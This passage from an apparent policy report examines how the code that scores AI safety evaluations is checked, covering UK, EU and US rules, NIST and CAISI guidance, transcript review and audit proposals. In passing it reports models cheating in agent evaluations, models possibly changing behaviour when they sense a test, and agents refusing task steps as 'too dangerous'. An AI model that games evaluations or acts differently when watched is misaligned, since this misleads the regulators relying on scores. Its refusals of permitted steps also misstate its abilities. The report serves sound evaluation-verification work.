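The National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, draws on both in its *Framework to review models* (2022). The framework reproduces a scale from the Macpherson review in which the checks increase with the complexity of the calculation and the risk to the organisation. The scale starts with written guidelines, testing by the developer and version control, then moves through periodic review, internal and external peer review, and internal audit to external audit. A calculation is "business critical" if, for example, an error in it could cause serious financial, legal or reputational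 damage.

The National Audit Office also says a reviewer can do the checks by reimplementing the calculations in different software or by comparing the formulas directly with the chosen method. The reviewer should also change the inputs, sometimes to implausible values, and see whether the output responds logically. METR's time-horizon method would have raised questions under this test, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when Barry improved the model's results on short tasks.

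On this scale, an evaluation that ministers relied on to decide whether a model was safe to release would probably deserve an external audit. But the framework is good-practice guidance, and the National Audit Office describes it as flexible rather than a checklist. In 2022, nine years after the Macpherson review, the office's auditors still found unrealistic assumptions and poor data in government models.

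AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so guidance for government departments is relevant to it. It is uncertain whether AISI applies this guidance to its evaluation code. Officials could argue that a harness isn't a model under the Treasury's definition, although a wrong pass rate can mislead a minister as badly as a wrong passenger forecast. The National Audit Office expects departments to keep a register of business-critical models, with a named senior owner and a log of checks for each. An entry for AISI's evaluations in such a register would be good evidence that AISI follows the guidance.

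### A provider facing a fine in the European Union

In the EU, the European Commission can run its own tests on a general-purpose model and fine the provider partly on the basis of the results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model through its interface, source code, weights or hosting infrastructure, up to the full access the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum connection speeds, which should reduce the timeouts that distort scores.

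This power covers the AI model but doesn't explicitly cover the provider's evaluation code. The Commission could argue that it needs that code to test the model properly, or use its separate power under the AI Act to request information.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, previous appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) called the draft criteria weaker than those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the past three years. The final version added a declaration of interests and allows the Commission to dismiss an expert who loses independence. A recent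 contract with a provider still doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The criteria also don't address who wrote or checked the expert's software.

Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations. The final regulation does not require this, so the provider may be the only party outside the Commission with a chance to find an error.

That chance comes when the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence, which can include source code. It can also ask to see the Commission's file. The provider itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file unredacted, under confidentiality terms. But the right of access excludes the "internal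 documents" of the Commission and several other bodies, including the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act.

The European Commission's regulation doesn't specify how these rules apply to the code used in the Commission's own tests. The table gives the most likely reading.

| Evaluation code | Could the provider or its outside experts examine it? |
|---|---|
| A public harness such as Inspect | Yes, without asking |
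| Code that the preliminary findings mention | Yes, if code counts as a "document" |
| An appointed firm's private scorer, on the file | Probably the outside experts only |
| A scorer from the scientific panel or the Commission's staff | Probably not, if the Commission calls it internal |
| Any private code that isn't on the file | No right under this regulation |

The result may therefore depend on who wrote the scorer and how the Commission files it, which are both unrelated to whether the scorer works. The Commission can still disclose internal material when necessary to prove an infringement.

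An earlier case suggests EU courts might require more. In 2013 the Commission stopped the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express, partly because of a statistical model of prices. The Commission had changed the model after its last discussions with UPS and didn't show UPS the final version, so the EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2017. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2019. UPS only had to prove that it could have defended itself better, not that the Commission would have decided differently.

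That case concerned a merger, and judges might accept more secrecy for a hacking benchmark that could help attackers. Still, a provider fined because of a score from code it had never seen would have a strong argument against the fine.

Access might also come too late to be useful. The provider can't see the file until it receives the preliminary findings, and the Commission must set confidentiality terms before the provider's experts can see it. If the experts got access after a week, they would have two weeks to read the code, test it and write up any errors, unless the Commission agreed to an extension.

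The provider may not have its own record of the test either, because the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. This keeps the evaluation confidential and makes it harder for the provider to recognise the test and adjust its model, but it also removes evidence of faults in the Commission's harness. For example, if the harness cut off long answers, the provider might need the Commission's transcripts to notice.

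A known-answer test like PTB's would avoid much of this difficulty, because the provider wouldn't need to see the scorer's code. The regulation lets a provider submit test outputs with agreed marks as evidence, but the Commission has no express duty to run them through the scorer.

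## What AI institutes and outside evaluators check now

AI institutes and outside evaluators mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check their evaluation code. By late 2026 they had written a good deal of sensible advice, and their published work follows some of it. Nearly all of the advice is about how evaluators should check their own work. None of the rules described so far clearly requires them to let anyone else test a scorer.

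### The written guidance

The two main documents are NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released as a draft in January 2026, and the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST, the draft draws on CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with American organisations, and the comment period closed on 31 March. There is no sign of a final version. The Network was still citing the draft in July, and the updates that NIST lists for CAISI up to late November include no final text, although they don't include the January draft either. (NIST now calls the centre CAISSI.)

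The Network wrote its guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and refers them to the NIST draft for more detail on writing code. The table lists the advice that is relevant to errors in evaluation code. The other two columns are inferences from how each step works.

| The Network's advice | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number every version and record which one produced each score | Which past scores a bug affected | The bug itself |
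| Build the code from separate, interchangeable modules | A fault in one part, by swapping that part | A fault in how the parts connect |
| Document what the evaluation measures and its known limits | A mismatch between code and protocol, if someone compares them | Anything the author overlooked |
| Keep full logs, including those of a model that grades answers | Wrong marks and answers cut short | Errors in the final statistics |
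| Start with small runs | Crashes, missing logs and implausible scores | Rare scoring errors |
| Read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs | Refusals, and correct work marked wrong | Bad work marked right |
| Compare results with the developer's published scores | A badly configured model | An error that both sides share |
| Check a model grader against human marks | A biased or erratic grader | Mistakes that people also make |
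| Preregister the tests | Choices made after seeing the results | Bugs in the code |

The Network recommends recording the code's version by saving its commit hash, a string of characters calculated from the exact contents of the code. Changing one line changes the hash, so it can serve the same purpose as the seal that metrologists put on a scale's software. The Network also suggests three-part version numbers such as 1.0.0, in which a change to the last part means a bug fix. This could mislead readers, because a bug fix can change scores more than a redesign. The correction to EleutherAI's MATH scorer raised the score for the benchmark's own solutions from about 70% to 100%, but under this scheme the version number might only change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. Evaluators who publish a fix should also publish its effect on existing scores.

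Small runs are good for catching large faults. The Network suggests that evaluators first experiment on two to five items. If the model answers five items correctly, a scorer that rejects 30% of correct answers has an 83% chance of rejecting at least one of them, and anyone who read the answers would notice. If the scorer rejects only 2%, as in the invented case of the hacking tasks, the chance falls to about 10%.

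The advice to compare results with the developer's scores is meant to catch models running in a degraded state, for example because a hosting company has limited their input length. The Network tells evaluators to investigate substantial discrepancies. But the comparison makes the developer's score the reference for an evaluation that is supposed to be independent of the developer. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the settings until the two scores match is like the second programmer in a clinical trial who adjusts a program until it reproduces the first programmer's results.

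The Network calls preregistration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before starting work on the model. As in a clinical trial, the plan only limits what evaluators can choose later, and a scorer can still implement it incorrectly.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network doesn't ask for a second party to read or test the evaluation code. It does recommend documentation, partly because it supports "external review", and it warns that third parties can't properly verify conclusions drawn from badly organised runs. An evaluator who followed all the advice would be easy to check, but could still publish without anyone having checked the code. NIST's announcement of AI 800-2 doesn't mention a second-party check either. Both the Network's advice and AI 800-2 are voluntary.

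Small evaluators may be unable to carry out even the checks that the Network recommends. The guide doesn't specify which steps they should prioritize when money is short. An outside review of the code would probably be among the first steps they cut, because it costs money and delays the report, and readers can't tell from the score that it was skipped.

The Network's guide also leaves out agent evaluations, tests of safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. The Network says many of the guide's practices still apply to agents, and refers readers to other work on designing scaffolds and isolated test machines. This is a large omission for regulators because hacking benchmarks usually test agents, and agent evaluations contain far more code than the multiple-choice tests the guide covers.

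CAISI has filled part of the gap. After finding that models had cheated in its own agent evaluations, it suggested that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes in tasks, and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. NIST calls these practices preliminary. AI 800-2 also covers agents to some extent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announced a draft on measuring how much AI helps people. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. NIST will take comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

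American officials haven't yet settled what verification means for AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment of an AI system. In August, NIST used the document to invite comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Until NIST settles these definitions, a law that required "verification" of AI evaluations would need to define the term itself.

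### Checking an evaluation through its logs

Institutes have made the most progress on analysing logs of what models did during a test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method that researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations developed together. One of its uses is to check whether an evaluation worked as intended.

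Their worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The agent attempts each task ten times, for 400 attempts in total, and an attempt passes when the agent submits the correct flag. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the transcripts. In several, the agent had declined an important step because it was "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The scorer had correctly recorded these attempts as failures, but they weren't evidence that the model lacked the skill.

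The researchers then searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals differently. They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner, which could be a second language model that reads each transcript. In the invented case of the 200 hacking tasks, if the model had refused one task it could solve, its score without the refusal would have been exactly 50%, and the stronger security would have been required.

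Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing transcripts at random but also deliberately including some, such as attempts that ran into a limit, suspiciously quick successes, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also advise reading both passes and failures. This is better than the Network's suggestion to concentrate on failures, because weak tests can let bad work pass. Yao and colleagues examined accepted submissions on five programming benchmarks and showed that about a third were wrong.

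Logs can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, researchers discovered only later that error messages showed the file path of the test files, which contained the word "benchmark". Such a message could indicate to a model that it was being tested, which might change its behavior.

This method has limits as a check on code. In the worked example, the researchers first removed empty and incomplete runs, which is reasonable for studying how a model behaves. But if a faulty harness crashed mainly on long attempts, this filter would remove the evidence of the fault, so anyone checking the harness should count the incomplete runs before removing them. Scanners can also be wrong. Dubois and colleagues report that language models are promising at finding explicit signs of cheating, but their performance varies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues'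 *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends testing the scanner's instructions on a separate set of logs that people have reviewed. It also recommends first checking that the harness records everything the analyst needs, since missing context is the most common obstacle.

### How CAISI checks its own results

CAISI is unusually open about some of these checks in its published evaluations. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own servers. It used a compressed version because that seemed to be what Z.ai offers its customers. To rule out a faulty configuration, CAISI reproduced two of the developer's scores, on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics contest AIME 2026.

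This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the evaluation code works. Scoring GPQA-Diamond only requires comparing two letters. CAISI's harder benchmarks give an agent tools and a time or token budget, then run hidden tests on what it built. A fault in the code for the tools, budgets or hidden tests would not change the GPQA-Diamond score.

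CAISI also rewrote ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to run on Inspect. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The scorer looks for 16 signs of success, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI could check the scoring thoroughly by running the same exploits through the original scorer and its own. Any disagreement would point to a bug or an ambiguity in one of them.

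The assessment also discloses that CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and that scores without it were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of these benchmarks, second among the five models. If its score alone had been 5% lower, it would have ranked last. Using the developer's prompt is defensible because the aim was to find out what the model can do, and readers who know about the prompt can allow for its effect.

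CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely" because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. That is plausible, since changing the scaffold alone can shift these scores by more than ten percentage points. But a bug that lowered scores would look the same to outsiders. CAISI could distinguish between the two explanations by running one model with another evaluator's scaffold and budget.

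### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most consequential disagreement about CAISI's results concerns another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own data showed it about level with American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the gap at about eight months.

CAISI measures overall capability with a statistical model from educational testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

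*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. CAISI converts capability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

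The gap was very uneven across the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Test items public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 | Yes |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | Yes |
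| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 | Yes |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | Yes |

Two of the three large gaps come from benchmarks whose items outsiders can't see, and CAISI wrote one of those benchmarks. The third gap, for hacking, includes a DeepSeek score that CAISI estimated with its statistical model from a subset of the tasks. A sceptic could reasonably ask how anyone outside CAISI can know these results are right.

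CAISI can fairly reply that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. It can also reply that private questions protect against models having seen the test in training, which would inflate DeepSeek's scores on public tests. But the scoring code can still be faulty when a benchmark is chosen in advance and kept secret.

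The size of the gap supports CAISI's result. The standard errors in the later GLM-5.2 assessment imply an uncertainty of about six points on the PortBench difference, so chance can't explain a gap of 34 points. A bug could explain it only by lowering the score of DeepSeek's model far more than GPT-5.5's. The most likely cause of such an error would be the limit on output. CAISI gave every model the same budget on PortBench, a million tokens weighted by type, and a model that reasons at greater length would reach it sooner. CAISI could resolve most of this doubt by publishing how often each model ran out of tokens, which wouldn't reveal any test items.

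CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it has a stake in comparisons between American and Chinese models. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Office of Senator Ted Budd praises the centre for "highlighting, in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones. Budd wrote to two White House officials after reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. If the reports were true, the halt was short or incomplete, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July. The episode still matters for verification because outsiders can't question the method behind an unpublished evaluation.

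### Shared code and joint tests

The review process for Inspect's shared evaluations comes closer to a second-party check than any institute's written guidance does. Many of these evaluations come from outside contributors, whom the project asks to supply automated tests and compare their scores with those in the original paper. Maintainers review the code before accepting it, so at least one person other than the author normally looks at each evaluation.

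Comparing scores with the original paper shows whether the new code is a faithful copy, but not whether the original was right. A perfect copy of SciCode, which is in the collection, would have reproduced the original scores along with the 192 defects that made the scorer reject correct solutions. The review also doesn't cover private tasks and scorers that developers or institutes add for their own use.

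UK AISI has also written down some of its engineering practice. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the institute showed its new Engineering Playbook to other members at the Network's July meeting in Seoul.

The Network's members have compared results in joint testing exercises. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that even small differences in method could affect how well their results agreed. A later exercise tested models in ten languages, and model graders and human reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same answers. Members later tested agents as well. These exercises are the closest AI equivalent to the comparisons metrologists make between laboratories. They have been better at showing how much results depend on prompts, settings and graders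 than at finding bugs, because a disagreement between two whole evaluations can have many causes.

Two institutes can also work on an evaluation together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their ExploitBench results for a Chinese model, with 95% confidence intervals. A second institute's staff may notice mistakes that the first institute's staff missed. But if both institutes relied on CAISI's rewritten version of ExploitBench, they used the same scorer, and their agreement would not be evidence that the scorer worked.

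### Test data that developers can't see

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that scores models on unseen test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It begins with models that work with both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Because NIST also does the scoring, a developer can't influence its result by writing a lenient scorer.

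This gives the scores managerial and technical independence from developers. It also means that every participant shares NIST's scorer, so an error in it would affect all of them. Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. Hu and colleagues could identify SciCode's defects because they could read the problems, and nobody outside NIST can do that for hidden data. To allow such checks, NIST would have to bring in outside experts under a confidentiality agreement or publish old items once it has replaced them.

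A statistical method from NIST could help those experts find the items to check. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces AI 800-3, explains how to estimate each question's difficulty from many models' answers, and suggests using the estimates to spot questions that may be faulty. A question with a wrong answer key would look extremely hard, since capable models would nearly always fail it. A question that really is extremely hard would look the same, and only someone who knows the subject can tell the two apart. NIST also ran what amounts to a known-answer test of the analysis by trying its statistical methods on simulated data, where the analyst knows the true answer.

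### METR's review of individual results

METR checks individual results more thoroughly than most evaluators do. It starts with trial runs, and after the full run several people review any suspicious attempts. These steps are well suited to finding cheating and broken tasks, but they cover only the individual scores. METR's statistical error was in the curve it later fitted to those scores.

### AI evaluation beside laboratories and drug trials

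Accredited laboratories and drug companies can also have their own staff check their software, so AI evaluators aren't unusual in having no outsider review their code. But no one has the power to make AI evaluators do the internal checks. A laboratory can lose its accreditation if it doesn't validate its software, and a drug company risks trouble with an inspector if it doesn't document its checks. An AI evaluator can skip every step in the Network's guide and still publish a score that a regulator can use.

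| | AI evaluation in late 2026 | Accredited laboratories | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the rules | Voluntary guidance, partly in draft | Conditions of accreditation | Guidelines that companies follow to win approval |
| Plan fixed before the result | Recommended, and CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance | Documented method and decision rule | Analysis plan final before the blind is broken |
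| Software checked before use | Small trial runs recommended | Validation required, again after changes | Systems validated, and analysis programs checked, in proportion to risk |
| Known-answer tests | Recommended for model graders | Reference materials and blind samples among the usual checks | Possible but not required |
| Second party checks the code | Not required, though maintainers review Inspect's shared evaluations | Not required, but an outside body assesses the laboratory | Not required, but double programming is a strong custom |
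| Results compared between organisations | Occasional joint tests | Required where possible and appropriate | Regulator may redo the analysis |
| Records | Logs, settings and code version recommended | Software changes authorised and documented | Each output traceable to a dated program |
| Error found after publication | No duty to tell users of the score | Effect on earlier work analysed, customers told if necessary | Inspectors can ask for results to be rebuilt from raw data |
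| What the regulator can see | Usually a report, sometimes a few samples | Certificates and test reports | In the US, patient data and the main analysis programs |

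## How a verification requirement could work in practice

A law requiring independent verification of evaluation code would have to specify who does the checking, who pays, and how much time and access the checkers get. Several published proposals for outside scrutiny of AI developers address these questions for whole models or companies, but none contains much about the code that produces the scores.

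### What existing proposals would do about the code

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates. The last column is an inference from the methods they list.

| Level | Duration | Cost | Likely effect on evaluation code |
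|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Auditors run their own tests and leave the developer's code unchecked |
| 2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Auditors repeat some of the developer's evaluations, which exposes cherry-picking but not a consistent scoring bug |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Auditors can examine any system, including a scorer |
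| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several teams with no shared dependencies verify the developer's claims |

An auditor might therefore not read a developer's scorer until level 3, which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult today. Level 3 is difficult because auditors would monitor a whole company for years. Reading a scorer is a much smaller job, so a regulator could add it to a level 2 audit, in which auditors already verify most or all of the developer's safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough. If that argument relies on a score, the auditors have good reason to check the code that produced it.

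Another proposal would have outside auditors run the evaluations that developers now run and report themselves. Developers would submit each model at least a week before release. The auditors would test it with a standard setup and, if the developer wished, with the developer's own harness and tools as well, and would publish both scores. A gap between the scores wouldn't prove that either setup had a bug, because sound harnesses also disagree. But auditors who saved the outputs could mark each set with both scorers. In the invented case of the 200 hacking tasks, they might get these counts of solved tasks:

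| | Developer's scorer | Standard scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from the developer's harness | 99 | 101 |
| Outputs from the standard harness | 92 | 94 |

Switching the harness changes the count by seven, which could be due to chance or to different prompts. Switching the scorer changes it by two on identical outputs, so the two scorers must score at least two answers differently, and a person can then read those answers. The extra scoring takes little work, but it only helps if the standard setup has its own scorer.

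Some US states favour licensed expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, that would assess AI systems against set criteria. California will let such bodies earn an official designation, and Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Neither state requires developers to hire one of these bodies.

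Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. This would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. A regulator with doubts about a score could use that money to have a second team rewrite the scorer. Kalkar and colleagues' open-ended list of information that evaluators should receive includes testing protocols and configuration records but doesn't mention evaluation code. They work for organisations in the evaluation field that could gain from such a system, but they would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess.

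In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab proposes that New York mandate assessments that include "capability replication". Accredited assessors would verify that a developer's own capability evaluations are accurate and not cherry-picked. This proposal comes closest to requiring a check of the code, since scores aren't accurate if the scoring code is broken. But an assessor could interpret "replication" as running the same code again, so the law would have to rule that out.

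In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a single US standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Developers would share models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would initially consult developers as it designed its tests, and later write its own secret tests. Every developer's result would then depend on the same scorer, as in NIST's programme with hidden test data, and the plan includes no outside check of that scorer. The tests might also change every quarter, so any check would have to be repeated about as often.

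Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this arrangement leaves measurement inside the institutions being measured. The objection is fair for the early tests, but weaker for later ones that the body writes without the developers. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST and now runs an AI company, wants CAISI to publish a set of evaluations alongside the classified ones. The precedent is FIPS 140, a NIST programme that has validated encryption products since 1995. If the public and classified tests ran on the same harness, outsiders could at least check the shared code.

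### Matching the check to the use of the score

None of these proposals makes the code check more thorough when more depends on the score. A regulator could do this with the four tiers below, each of which adds to the checks in the tiers above it.

| Use of the score | Added check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer only discloses it | Known-answer tests, a recorded code version, and published code where that is safe | The developer's evaluation team |
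| Officials or company staff weigh it with other evidence | Code review and a random sample of transcripts | Developer staff who didn't write the code |
| It decides whether a duty applies, and is far from the threshold | New known-answer tests and a new sample of transcripts | An independent reviewer |
| It decides whether a duty applies and is near the threshold, or it helps to earn an exemption | Reimplementation of the scorer and the statistics, then rescoring of every saved output | An independent second party |

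Results far from the threshold take less work to check, because only a large error could change the outcome, and large errors are easier to find. Suppose the model in the invented case had solved only 40 of the 200 tasks. For its true score to be 50%, the scorer would have to have rejected 60 correct solutions among the 160 attempts marked unsolved. A reviewer who read ten of those attempts at random would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one wrongly rejected solution. If the model had solved 99 tasks, a single wrong verdict among the 101 unsolved attempts could change the outcome. The reviewer would have to read 96 of them for a 95% chance of including that error, so it would make sense to read all 101.

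In the top tier, the second party would work from the protocol without seeing the original code. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, used a similar method on its own results, recalculating the statistics with a second program that used different algorithms and shared no code with the first. The answer keys came from the document text as the model saw it, because keys taken from the program that generated the documents might not match that text. Separate code catches many mistakes, but it counts as independent verification only if a separate party writes it.

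These checks would probably cost much less than a full audit. Suppose a reviewer costs $150 an hour and needs half an hour to read a hacking transcript. Reviewing a sample of 100 would cost $7,500. If two programmers each spent two weeks rewriting the scorer and the statistics, their 160 hours would add $24,000 at the same rate. The total of $31,500 is about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit. These figures are illustrative. A science benchmark would also need experts to check its answers, and a scorer that inspects a simulated machine could take much longer to rewrite.

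### What a sample of transcripts can find

The formula is the same as for known-answer tests. If a bug affects a share *f* of the items, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts include at least one affected item is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of items affected | 20 transcripts | 100 transcripts | 300 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | 99.8% |
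| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 78% |

A sample of 100 transcripts will usually reveal a bug that affects a few per cent of items, but it can easily miss a rarer one. If the reviewer finds no errors in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. On a 200-task benchmark that is six tasks, which is too many to ignore when a score is close to a threshold.

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every affected item. If the reviewer recognises only a share *r* of them, the chance of finding the bug falls to 1 − (1 − *rf*)^*n*. According to Hu and colleagues' assessment of SciCode, a software engineer might recognise only 42 of the 192 defects that lowered scores, or 22%. At that rate, a review of 100 transcripts has about a 35% chance of finding a bug that affects 2% of items, compared with 87% if the reviewer recognises every affected item. Paying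 one physicist to read physics transcripts could be more useful than doubling the number of transcripts an engineer reads.

Reviewers can also choose a better sample. The Cybench example had 400 transcripts, ten for each task. If one task has a faulty scorer, a random sample of 40 transcripts has only about a two-in-three chance of including an attempt at that task. Choosing one transcript from each task guarantees one. When reviewers are checking a result against a danger threshold, most of the sample should come from attempts marked as failures.

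The developer shouldn't choose which transcripts the reviewer reads or know the selection in advance. The reviewer also needs a complete list of attempts, including crashed runs. Without it, the developer could leave out unfavorable attempts before the transcripts are selected.

### Checking tests that must stay secret

Auditors already read confidential code in other fields. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code. Outside evaluators of AI usually have much less access. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) rates legal frameworks by whether an independent verifier could reproduce the safety claims they call for. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit scores fairly well because outsiders can repeat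 its tests by querying the system. California's SB 53 scores badly because the kind of access verifiers would need isn't widely used.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to protect. A developer may want to hide its scorer and test items, while the checker needs to hide the known answers so that the developer can't adjust the scorer to pass. Five arrangements could help, and they work best together.

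The simplest way to verify a scorer is to test it on harmless items. A checker could write 50 harmless hacking puzzles in the same format as the secret ones, solve some and fail others, and see whether the scorer marks all 50 correctly. The checker never has to see a dangerous task. This method tests the general code but not the answer key or any scoring rule written for a single secret item. It works least well for biology questions with free-text answers, where the marking instructions for each question may contain the dangerous information.

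Cleared reviewers can see everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. Members of these teams may read confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The reviewers could work on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the best format for outside evaluations but not yet feasible. However, they have in mind evaluators who study the inside of a model, whereas someone checking a scorer needs only the code, the protocol and the saved outputs. The main limit is that few people have the clearance, programming skill and subject knowledge, and nobody else can check their conclusions.

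Developers could also keep the test items private but run them on a public harness, so that anyone could check the code that sends prompts, applies limits and calculates averages. The private scorer would still need its own check, and the developer would have to show that it hadn't modified the public harness code.

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to show that its code and protocol haven't changed since testing began. Before testing, it publishes a hash of them (a short string that identifies an exact version), and a reviewer who later receives the files can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. If the developer commits to multiple-choice answers one at a time, it has to add a long random number to each before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash every option and see which one matched. A commitment doesn't show that the code is correct, or even that the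 developer used it to produce the score.

Secure computing environments can supply some of that missing evidence. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can certify which program it loaded. The developer could supply the model and the evaluator could supply the test, without either seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on special hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The certificate would show which scoring program ran, but that program could still be faulty.

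### Fitting the checks into the time available

The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government up to 30 days of access, or about 21 business days. An auditor who receives a model a week before release has five business days. Each of these periods has to cover both the tests and any check on them. A level 2 audit takes months, so it wouldn't fit into any of them.

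Fortunately, most evaluation code exists before the model does, so checkers can do the slow work early.

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| Before the model is ready | Review the code, run known-answer tests, write the second scorer, record the code version |
| During the tests | Confirm the version, count crashed and cut-off runs |
| In the last few days | Read the sample of transcripts, rescore the saved outputs, resolve disagreements |
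| After release | Read a larger sample, publish any corrections |

Three reviewers could read 100 transcripts in about two days, at half an hour per transcript. A conventional scoring program can usually rescore saved outputs within hours. The final checks could therefore fit into one week if the tests finished early that week. The plan fails if the evaluators have to rewrite the scaffold at the last moment because the new model works differently from the old one.

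A regulator needs a rule for checks that finish late, because otherwise a developer could benefit from delay. It could treat an unchecked score near the threshold as provisional and require the stronger safeguards until the check is complete. Developers would then have a reason to submit their code early and answer questions quickly. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest allowing "insufficient evidence" as an official finding so that a company can't gain by withholding information.

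### When the code or the score changes

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version evaluators tested, so an updated model would need a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues similarly want certificates to lapse after a "material" change, though they acknowledge that nobody agrees on what counts as material.

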